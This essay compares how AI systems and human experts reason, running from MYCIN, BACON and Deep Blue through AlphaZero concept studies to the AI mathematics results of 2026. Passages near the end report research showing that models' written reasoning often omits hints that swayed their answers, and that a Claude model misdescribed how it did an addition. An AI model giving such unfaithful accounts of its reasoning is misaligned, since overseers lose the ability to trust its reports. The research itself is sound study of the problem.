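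MYCIN used the specialists' knowledge to reach the same conclusions, but it reasoned differently. It started from a question, such as which organisms were likely, and worked backwards through the relevant rules, whereas an experienced doctor will often recognise a disease from a few signs. Matching experts' performance is therefore weak evidence that an AI thinks like them, even when its knowledge came from them.

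### BACON and Kepler's third law

From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Simon and others developed BACON, a program that attempted to automate part of scientific discovery. It used a few simple rules to spot constants and trends in data. In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979), Langley reports that one version rediscovered the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Kepler's third law, among others.

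Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, *D*, to the time it takes to go round, *P*. Three of BACON's rules are enough to find it:

- If a quantity stays constant, propose a law.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, consider their product.

Here are the figures for the six planets known to Kepler, with distances in multiples of the Earth's distance and times in years.

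| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two terms to get *D*³/*P*², which is constant to within about 0.2%. If the program tolerates such small deviations, it can then propose that the square of the time is proportional to the cube of the distance.

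An obvious objection is that people had already done the hard part by choosing to compare distance and time and leaving out each planet's brightness, colour and number of moons. Kepler, who had no such help, began looking for a relation between the planets' distances and periods in the 1590s, partly because he suspected that the sun moved the planets, and found this one only in 1618. Later versions of BACON partly met the objection by introducing new quantities, including one that corresponds to mass, but people still chose the initial measurements.

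Finding the formula isn't trivial, though, even with the right two columns of numbers. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave the planetary data to 14 people without telling them what it was. Four found the law and a fifth came close. Their search methods resembled BACON's, which suggests the program was a fair model of how people look for a formula once they have the data. Nobody had tested how BACON would choose what to measure, which is where scientific judgement matters most.

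All these programs got their methods or knowledge from people, so any resemblance to experts could be due to that alone. Researchers eventually built strong chess and Go programs that did not copy people.

### Deep Blue

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from. Examining every sequence of four plies therefore means looking at about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions, and examining eight plies means looking at over two trillion. Programs can skip many of these. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent win a rook. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. The program then uses a formula to score the position at the end of each remaining sequence.

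IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for an average move. The masters in Gobet's study examined an average of 58 positions in total. Bilalić and colleagues call Deep Blue's method "distinctly non-human". A prediction based on de Groot's work that a champion program would consider only a few well-chosen moves would have been wrong.

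Deep Blue still used a lot of human knowledge. Its designers took the terms of the scoring formula from chess books, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. It used roughly the same criteria as a master to evaluate positions, but relied on fast search where a master would consider only a few moves.

### Go and move 37

The same approach failed in Go. A player has around 250 legal moves on each turn, and a formula for judging who is ahead is much harder to write. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn from records of games or by playing.

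AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players normally avoid this because it invites the opponent to take secure territory underneath. Commentators at first thought it might be a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. The stone later proved valuable for its influence over the centre, and AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, the part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games put the chance that a person would play there at about one in 10,000. The program played the move anyway because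 its search and self-play training indicated that it was good.

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows that a system can begin by imitating experts and still find good moves that they would almost never consider. In the fourth game, Lee played a good move, his 78th, that AlphaGo had given a similarly tiny probability. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. So human experts and AlphaGo each judged some good moves implausible.

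### AlphaZero

DeepMind's next programs did not learn from human games. AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, started with only the rules and at first played at random. Its neural network, a large adjustable formula, takes in a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to decide which sequences of moves to explore, and usually finds a better move than the network would produce alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search result and to predict the outcome of the game. The improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

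DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* reports that AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on chess and 13 days on Go. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching far fewer positions: 60,000 per second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish, according to DeepMind. An earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gives slightly higher figures of 80,000 and 70 million, and 16,000 for AlphaZero in Go. A human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told reporters in remarks published by VentureBeat.

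| Player | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess | 200 million | 36 billion |
| Stockfish in 2018, chess | 60 million | 11 billion |
| AlphaZero, chess | 60,000 | 11 million |
| AlphaZero, Go | 16,000 | 3 million |
| Human grandmaster, chess | under 1 | about 100 |

Like a chess master, AlphaZero uses learned judgement to decide which moves to consider. But it examines about 100,000 times as many positions as a grandmaster and about a thousandth as many as Stockfish, a conventional chess program, so on this measure it is closer to Stockfish. It also does much more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish did. It learned from tens of millions of games, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

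Fast search remained useful after chess programs learned to judge positions. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to it, and according to Bilalić and colleagues it became the best engine again.

### Human concepts in a machine that never saw a human game

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), written with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examines whether humans can understand what AlphaZero learned. If they could not, human chess knowledge would look specific to human minds.

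The researchers started with ideas that people use to judge positions, such as how exposed the king is or how freely the pieces can move. Computer code, much of it from Stockfish, can score a position on each idea. To find out whether the same scores could be calculated from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, the researchers fitted a simple weighted sum of those numbers for each idea and tested it on new positions. They repeated this at many points in training and at every layer of the network. If the weighted sum predicts king safety well, the network contains information about king safety in an accessible form.

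Many of the human concepts appeared in AlphaZero, in a familiar order. Material (the value of each side's pieces) began to affect its assessments after about 16,000 of the million training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to affect them at around 32,000 steps. By about 128,000 steps, its piece values were close to the conventional ones, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

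Kramnik reached much the same conclusion without having seen these results. He looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version trained for 16,000 steps lost to the one trained for 32,000 mainly because it evaluated material poorly. In games between versions from later in training, the more trained version won largely because it evaluated king safety better and was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

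However, AlphaZero did not repeat the history of human chess. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular only gradually. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 first moves equal weight and then narrowed them down. Separate training runs could also end up preferring different moves. In one well-known opening, two of four runs strongly preferred the Berlin defence, which people had undervalued until Kramnik made it fashionable, while the other two preferred the traditional reply. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, which suggests that chance determines AlphaZero's preference when neither move is clearly better.

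These results are good evidence that the value of material and the danger of an exposed king come from chess itself. For those concepts, they should substantially raise *p*, the probability in the earlier worked example that the trait is task-driven. However, the method shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may not use it, or may use something else that correlates with it. The researchers could also find only the concepts they looked for, and some of those, many to do with pawns, hardly showed up.

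### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't. They compared sequences of moves that AlphaZero favoured with inferior sequences from the same search to find patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept.

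The researchers filtered the candidate concepts first by whether they could be taught and then by whether they were new. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of those left.

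Then they tried to teach the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters: Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. The players received no name or description of any concept. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved; the largest gain was from none of 12 to five, and the smallest was from six of 16 to seven of 15. Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

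In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move created a small weakness that, in one continuation, let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Players know each idea separately, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them.

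The study had only four players and no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. It also counted a puzzle as solved only if the player agreed with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that seeing the solutions may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of what makes AlphaZero superhuman, and that expert players had missed it for centuries.

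The longer first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), offers some guesses about why AlphaZero's style differs from that of human experts. People learn principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which direct their attention and may stop them from considering exceptions. They also get tired and play against fallible opponents. A grandmaster with a winning position therefore tends to simplify it, and one with a drawn position may complicate it in the hope of a mistake. AlphaZero's training assumed an opponent as good as itself and gave no reward for winning quickly, so it sometimes chose a slow win. If these guesses are right, much of the difference in style comes from human limits and what AlphaZero's training rewarded.

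### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers have repeatedly made the same mistake for seventy years by building human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a general method that can use far more computation later does much better. Because the cost of computation keeps falling, methods that can use more of it eventually do better. Search and learning are the two that seem to improve without limit as computation increases.

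His examples include Deep Blue and the Go programs, and the pattern also appears outside games. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some researchers used methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but these lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but later switched to networks that learn what to look for.

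Human knowledge contributed somewhat more to AI's victories than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue's scoring formula contained a lot of human chess knowledge, and AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat Lee. But AlphaZero used neither and was stronger than both systems, so the general trend supports him.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the range of problems suited to search and learning ends. Board games suit them extremely well because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game has a definite result. These features almost perfectly match the conditions for learning from feedback that Kahneman and Klein described. A biologist, however, can't run a million experiments overnight, and may not know for years whether one was worth doing.

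### A poor guide or a poor blueprint?

Even if copying experts is a bad way to build AI, studying them may still help predict what AI will do. Sutton's argument is about what programmers should put into a system, not what the finished system will do. AlphaZero's designers gave it no rule about the value of a rook, yet it came to value rooks much as people do. Sutton objects to building our discoveries into AI, but he doesn't object to AI making the same discoveries itself, and he writes that "we want AI agents that can discover like we can".

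His complaint about "building in how we think we think" suggests another reason the older programs fell short. Programmers could write down only what experts could tell them, which left out much of what experts recognise. Research that relies less on experts' own descriptions, such as the chess memory experiments, could still be a useful guide.

How well human experts predict a machine's approach depends on the trait. Chess masters were a good guide to which features of a position matter, because those features affect who wins whether the player is human or machine. But they were a poor guide to how much a machine would search, because that depends on how quickly it can examine each position, and computers are vastly faster than people. This is roughly what Griffiths's account of human limits predicts. However, Deep Blue reached the top level of chess with a method quite unlike AlphaZero's,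 so a task may allow several good methods, and showing that experts use one does not rule out the others.

Experts are an even worse guide to how a machine will fail. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by self-play and is stronger than any person. They found that KataGo could overlook the danger to a large group of its stones when the group formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. Nobody could have predicted the weakness by studying Go masters, because even a moderately strong human player would have seen the threat.

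The history of games suggests that in scientific work, an AI's resemblance to human experts will depend on how easily it can test ideas. Where it can test them quickly and get a clear answer, as with many calculations, it may succeed by trying far more possibilities than any scientist would. Where each test takes weeks in a laboratory, even a very fast AI can run only a few of a huge number of possible experiments, so it needs good judgement about which are promising. In that case it is more likely to resemble human experts, at least in what it pays attention to.

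## Why would a modern AI reason like an expert, and does it?

AlphaZero learned to value many of the same things in chess as people do, although it never saw a human game. Sotala gives a general reason to expect this kind of resemblance, but his argument predates today's language models and is mainly about what an AI learns to notice. How an AI puts its reasoning into words is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies since 2025.

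### Sotala's argument

The argument starts from the fact that even a very fast computer can't work through every possibility in most real problems. An AI therefore has to find regularities in the world and rely on them, as people do. It has to learn which features of a situation predict what will happen and ignore the rest.

Sotala describes an expert as someone who has learned the smallest set of cues that shows how to act in a given situation, and so can choose well with little thought. One of his examples, taken from Klein, is a lieutenant whose crew was fighting a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. Three cues were enough for him to order everyone out: the water had little effect, the room was much hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about, and the floor collapsed as soon as the crew had left.

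Neural networks also learn which features of the data to use. A cue that predicts a collapse does so whether a person or an AI uses it. So if experts have found something close to the smallest set of cues that works, and AI training also favours a small set that works, experts and AIs should end up with similar representations.

Sotala became more cautious about this conclusion as he revised his paper. In a 2016 draft, he called expert representations "in a sense an optimal solution" and thought this a strong reason to expect roughly human-like ones in AI. In the later version, he says only that at least some of an AI's representations will probably be roughly human-like, because there is no advantage in using more data than a correct decision needs. The AI might also have larger representations that use its ability to process more data at once.

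The weaker claim is enough for Sotala's purpose, which is to show that human-like representations could already make an AI superhuman. But predicting how an AI will reason requires knowing how large the subset is. Sotala also relies on the lack of any serious rival account of how expertise works. That is a fair point about psychology, but people may have had no reason to develop a theory of kinds of expertise that no person has.

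### How many cues are enough?

The best number of cues depends on how much time it takes to attend to one more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cue gives the right decision in half of all cases and that each further cue halves the remaining errors. With *k* cues, the decision is right with probability 1 − 0.5^*k*. Suppose also that, given the time it takes, a person should attend to another cue only if it adds at least ten percentage points of accuracy. The third cue is worthwhile because it raises accuracy from 75% to 87.5%. The fourth would add only about six points, so the person should stop at three.

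Now suppose that a machine can attend to a cue with a hundredth of the effort, so a cue is worth using if it adds at least 0.1 points of accuracy. The machine should use nine cues, which give 99.8% accuracy. Its set is three times as large as the human's, though each is the smallest set that makes sense for its user.

In this example, the machine's nine cues could include the person's three, as Sotala's cautious version suggests. But when extra cues take little effort to use, it may be better to combine hundreds of weak ones that no expert would bother with. Sotala himself mentions a study that predicted people's private traits from the Facebook pages they had liked. One of the informative pages was about being confused after waking up from a nap.

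Neural networks that recognize images can give the same answers as people while relying partly on different cues. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change but a network misidentifies the object. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the networks respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the conclusion of some critics that the networks had not really learned what the objects were.

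Physics provides a harder test, because physicists already have a very compact description of planetary motion. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a neural network that learned from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, but it relied on a patchwork of statistical regularities and had no representation of gravity. Its training rewarded accurate predictions and didn't favour one short law over many special rules that predicted equally well. Physicists have more reason to prefer a short law, because they have to remember it, teach it and apply it to things other than planets. The network might have needed a representation more like gravity if its training had also included tides and falling apples.

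Experts also probably don't always find the best cues that people could use. In professions with poor feedback, simple formulas often do as well as experienced practitioners or better, and chess grandmasters had overlooked some of AlphaZero's ideas. Sotala's argument is therefore strongest where people have had good feedback for a long time and an AI must handle cases too varied for shortcuts to work.

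### Learning from what people wrote

A second reason for a language model to resemble experts is that it can learn habits of thought from their writing. This makes some resemblance very likely, but mostly to the parts of thinking that people write down.

Published proofs, like the scientific papers Medawar complained about, usually leave out the approaches that failed. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of how people work through problems in 200,000 documents from two large collections of mathematical text. Even there, few writers checked a step or gave up on one approach and tried another.

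Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this. If a model occasionally checks its work, and checking leads to more right answers, training will make it check more often. But training can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. Gandhi and colleagues designed their main experiment to test how much this limit matters.

### Four habits and a number puzzle

The experiment used a game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the game by reinforcement learning. Both were poor at it at first. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

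The researchers traced the difference to four habits that they regard as typical of expert human problem solvers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before training began. Its scores then rose as it did more checking and backtracking, while Llama hardly did either.

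Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by training Llama on worked examples that displayed particular habits, then repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama did about as well as Qwen after training on examples that included backtracking. Examples with meaningless filler of the same length did not help, so longer responses alone could not explain Llama's gains.

In another version, every example showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer, and Llama improved just as much. This makes sense if the examples mainly showed Llama how to check and start again, since the reinforcement learning could later teach it which answers were right.

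When the examples contained all four habits, training led Llama to check and backtrack more, but to set fewer subgoals and work backwards less. In Countdown, a player can try many combinations and see at once whether each is right, so the game presumably rewards trial and error more than planning. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

Both explanations of the resemblance therefore seem right. Llama had to acquire the habits before it could improve, and the task then determined which ones lasted. In a final experiment, the researchers selected mathematical documents from the web that already showed the four habits, rearranged each into a question, some reasoning and an answer, and gave Llama those instead of puzzle examples. It again caught up with Qwen, which suggests habits learned from general text can be enough.

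The experiment doesn't show that either model thinks like an expert. Gandhi and colleagues assumed that experts have these habits and did not test any experts. The habits are also very general. A child doing a jigsaw checks whether pieces fit and takes out the ones that don't. Experts differ from children mainly in knowing what to check and when to give up, as Schoenfeld found with his students. How often a model checks its work is weak evidence of either skill.

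### Models and people on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared AI reasoning directly with people's in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from psychology research, including the four habits above, and used a language model to look for each element in about 192,000 pieces of written reasoning from 18 models. For the comparison, they wrote 30 new problems. People thought aloud while solving them, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 of the models attempted the same problems in writing.

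The participants were members of the public, and the problems needed no special knowledge. The study therefore compares AI with ordinary people, though some of its results are also relevant to experts.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' reasoning, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there after adjusting for length. Part of this gap may come from comparing speech with writing, since people thinking aloud skip steps they find obvious. But people referred to their own abilities and circumstances more often than the models did. One problem asked the solver to imagine a close friend who takes days to answer messages. A participant talked about why slow replies hurt and what the friendship was worth. One model treated the case as a situation that "the user described" and went through the possible diagnoses in order. Both concluded that the friends had different communication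 styles.

Success was associated with the same elements of reasoning in people and models, including reasoning forward from known facts, picking out the relevant details, and dividing the problem into parts. Li and colleagues suggest that any reasoner may need these elements to solve the problems. If so, they are task-driven traits, though training on human text could also explain why the models have them.

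The models failed quite differently from people. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning usually became less coherent, and some remarked that they were bad at this kind of problem. When the models got a problem wrong, their reasoning was almost as coherent as when they got it right, but they checked individual steps about 70% less. A reader who relies on muddled arguments as a warning sign would therefore miss many of the models' mistakes.

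The models also checked themselves much less on open-ended problems than on problems with a definite answer, whereas people checked about equally often on both. Li and colleagues think this comes from training on answers a computer can verify. A model that learned to check sums by redoing them may not have learned how to check an answer it can't recalculate.

The most informative result about expertise is that the models most often started by building a solution straight away, while their successful attempts tended to start by working out which features of the problem mattered. Similarly, psychologists found in the early 1980s that human experts first worked out which principles a problem involved, while novices went by its surface features. In this respect, the models typically reasoned more like novices, but their successful attempts tended to be closer to expert reasoning.

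Li and colleagues then gave models written instructions based on the successful pattern for each type of problem. For the strongest third of the models, this raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas. The weakest third lost an average of 3.6 points across all problem types. So the stronger models could already reason this way but often didn't unless prompted. But these were openly available models, many of them small, and the best systems of late 2026 may well need less prompting.

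### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

All this evidence concerns what models write. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of written reasoning, notes that it is debatable whether such reasoning is even meant to resemble human thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. A model could write like a mathematician while computing by different mechanisms.

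Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Most of the people helped by a hint in Maier's two-cord experiment also failed to mention it.

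Arithmetic is an even clearer example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the activity inside another Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated roughly how large the sum was, while another computed that the last digit had to be 5, and combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. It had evidently learned this explanation from people, while the method it used came from practice at getting sums right.

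That sum was easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down. The text matters more on a long problem, because the model can't keep all its intermediate results in a single step of computation and uses the text to store them. The Countdown experiment supports this to some extent, since meaningless filler did not help Llama. But even in that experiment, the text became less informative with practice. Qwen at first wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", and later tried one combination after another without comment.

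A model's written reasoning is thus rather like an expert's own account. On a hard problem, it is decent evidence of which steps the model considered but poor evidence of why it considered them. Klein's lieutenant at first attributed his decision to leave the house to extra-sensory perception. Only later questioning brought out the cues he had noticed, which were the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect on the fire. Researchers can also look inside a model's network, which they can do far better than they can look inside a person's brain.

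### The mathematics of 2026

The studies above used fairly easy problems. In 2026, AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so we can compare AI with experts at the top of their field. The results differ greatly in style.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could have many more such pairs than a suitably scaled square grid. An internal model at the AI company OpenAI disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The AI produced an argument that experts could follow and check, as a human expert would have.

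The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Anthropic's model Fable produced, is even easier to check. The conjecture states that if a function built from polynomials maps points in a space to points in the same space, and stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so a short calculation can confirm it. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Something must therefore have narrowed the search, as a mathematician's judgement does, though it may not have been the same kind of judgement.

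With elliptic curves, AI took an existing human method further. These curves come from a type of cubic equation, and a curve's rank measures how rich its supply of whole-number and fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered twenty years earlier.

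The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks least like the work of a human expert. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would show that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

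Lean requires steps that a mathematician would skip, so some of the length comes from the language. But when Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026). It would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day. A separate attempt at a proof by the human mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo runs to 940 pages, and he says it is far from ready (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

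In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37 in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest of mental pursuits. Go players could see the purpose of move 37 by the end of the game, but nobody can yet give a comparable explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

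Mathematicians care about short, illuminating proofs partly for reasons Griffiths's account would predict. A proof has to fit in someone's head, and other people have to be able to referee, teach and build on it. An AI with a large memory and an automatic checker needs none of this. The proof is the best evidence so far that an AI can do expert work without an important feature of expert thinking, and that this feature depends on human limits.

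It is weaker evidence of how Claude searched for the proof. The Lean code, like a journal article, leaves out what didn't work. Claude may have used analogies, special cases and other methods from Polya's list thousands of times along the way. It is also hard to know how much of the direction came from Alpöge, who is an expert himself.

AI's results on famous problems would be a poor sample if it had solved only those that happened to suit it. That is less likely for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had been naming it in advance for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should work for anything we can definitely test. Many scientific questions are harder to test than a proof, so results in mathematics may still make AI look more capable than it is in other fields.

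### An excellent student or an Einstein?

Before these results, the best-known case against comparing AI with great scientists was Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* (2025). Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that AI resembled an excellent student, as he had once been. He found school easy and could predict the exam questions, but when he started a PhD he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could come up with little that wasn't already in a book.

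Wolf thinks the great breakthroughs came from people who questioned what everyone had taught them, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine Einstein as a very good student with even better marks. Current training rewards models for giving the expected answer, so it produces what he calls "yes-men on servers", which fill in gaps between things people already know. The usual tests can't reveal the problem because they consist of hard questions that somebody can already answer.

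Djajadikerta gives an example of how existing knowledge can limit what a learner discovers. In the 1840s the physician William Farr compared cholera deaths across London and found they were highest on low ground. He blamed bad air collecting there, but the cause was the contaminated river. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak. But it could not have inferred that a microbe in the water was responsible, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

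Some of what Wolf wrote is now out of date, including his claim that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts and mostly filled gaps. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture also contradicted what a great expert had believed, so a system trained on expert writing does not have to agree with experts.

Wolf foresaw part of this. He was confident that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and he said that this would not change his mind. He considered even move 37 a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He thought the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing a game as good as Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025). In mathematics, it might be connecting two unrelated fields and so opening a new area of research.

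By that standard, his main claim still holds in 2026. AI answered the questions described above, but people had posed all of them, most long before language models existed.

But the standard would also exclude many great mathematicians. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers distinguishes people who mainly want to solve problems from those who mainly want to build theories, and gives Erdős as an example of the first kind. It would be odd to call Erdős an excellent student rather than an expert. AI in 2026 is better described as an expert problem solver whose ability to find new problems is largely unknown.

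We don't know whether AI can ask good questions, partly because hardly anyone has tested it. A computer can check a proof within days, but it may take decades to see whether a new question was a good one. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's explained the known experiments about equally well in 1905, as Djajadikerta points out, and only later work showed which was more fruitful. This slow feedback makes it hard to train an AI to ask good questions, and equally hard to tell whether it already can. Wolf suggests training a model without any information about a recent discovery and seeing whether it asks the questions that led there. That would be a fairer test than giving it another famous problem to solve, although it is difficult to keep a discovery out of so much training text.

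### Can one scale rank people and machines?

Wolf's comparison assumes a ranking that puts a student below an expert and an expert below Einstein. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any such ranking for minds in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each counts.

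Whether an AI or a person scores higher overall can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose an AI scores 95 out of 100 at proving theorems and 40 at making sense of a cluttered room, and a person scores 60 and 90. If the two tasks count equally, the person is ahead by 75 to 67.5. If theorems count for 70%, the AI is ahead by 78.5 to 69. Neither weighting is a mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think choosing a weighting because it reflects what people are good at would be like a dolphin judging us by our echolocation.

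A single scale still has some merit. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is roughly true of language models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that one underlying score accounted for about 80% of the differences between models on a set of standard tests. So it can be reasonable to call one language model more capable than another. But the score works because the models are similar in design and training, so it gives no reason to put people on the same scale.

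Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI, with its unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, "strange intelligence", and they draw two practical lessons. A ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. An outstanding result on one kind of task is not evidence of broad ability, even if a person who achieved it would certainly have that ability.

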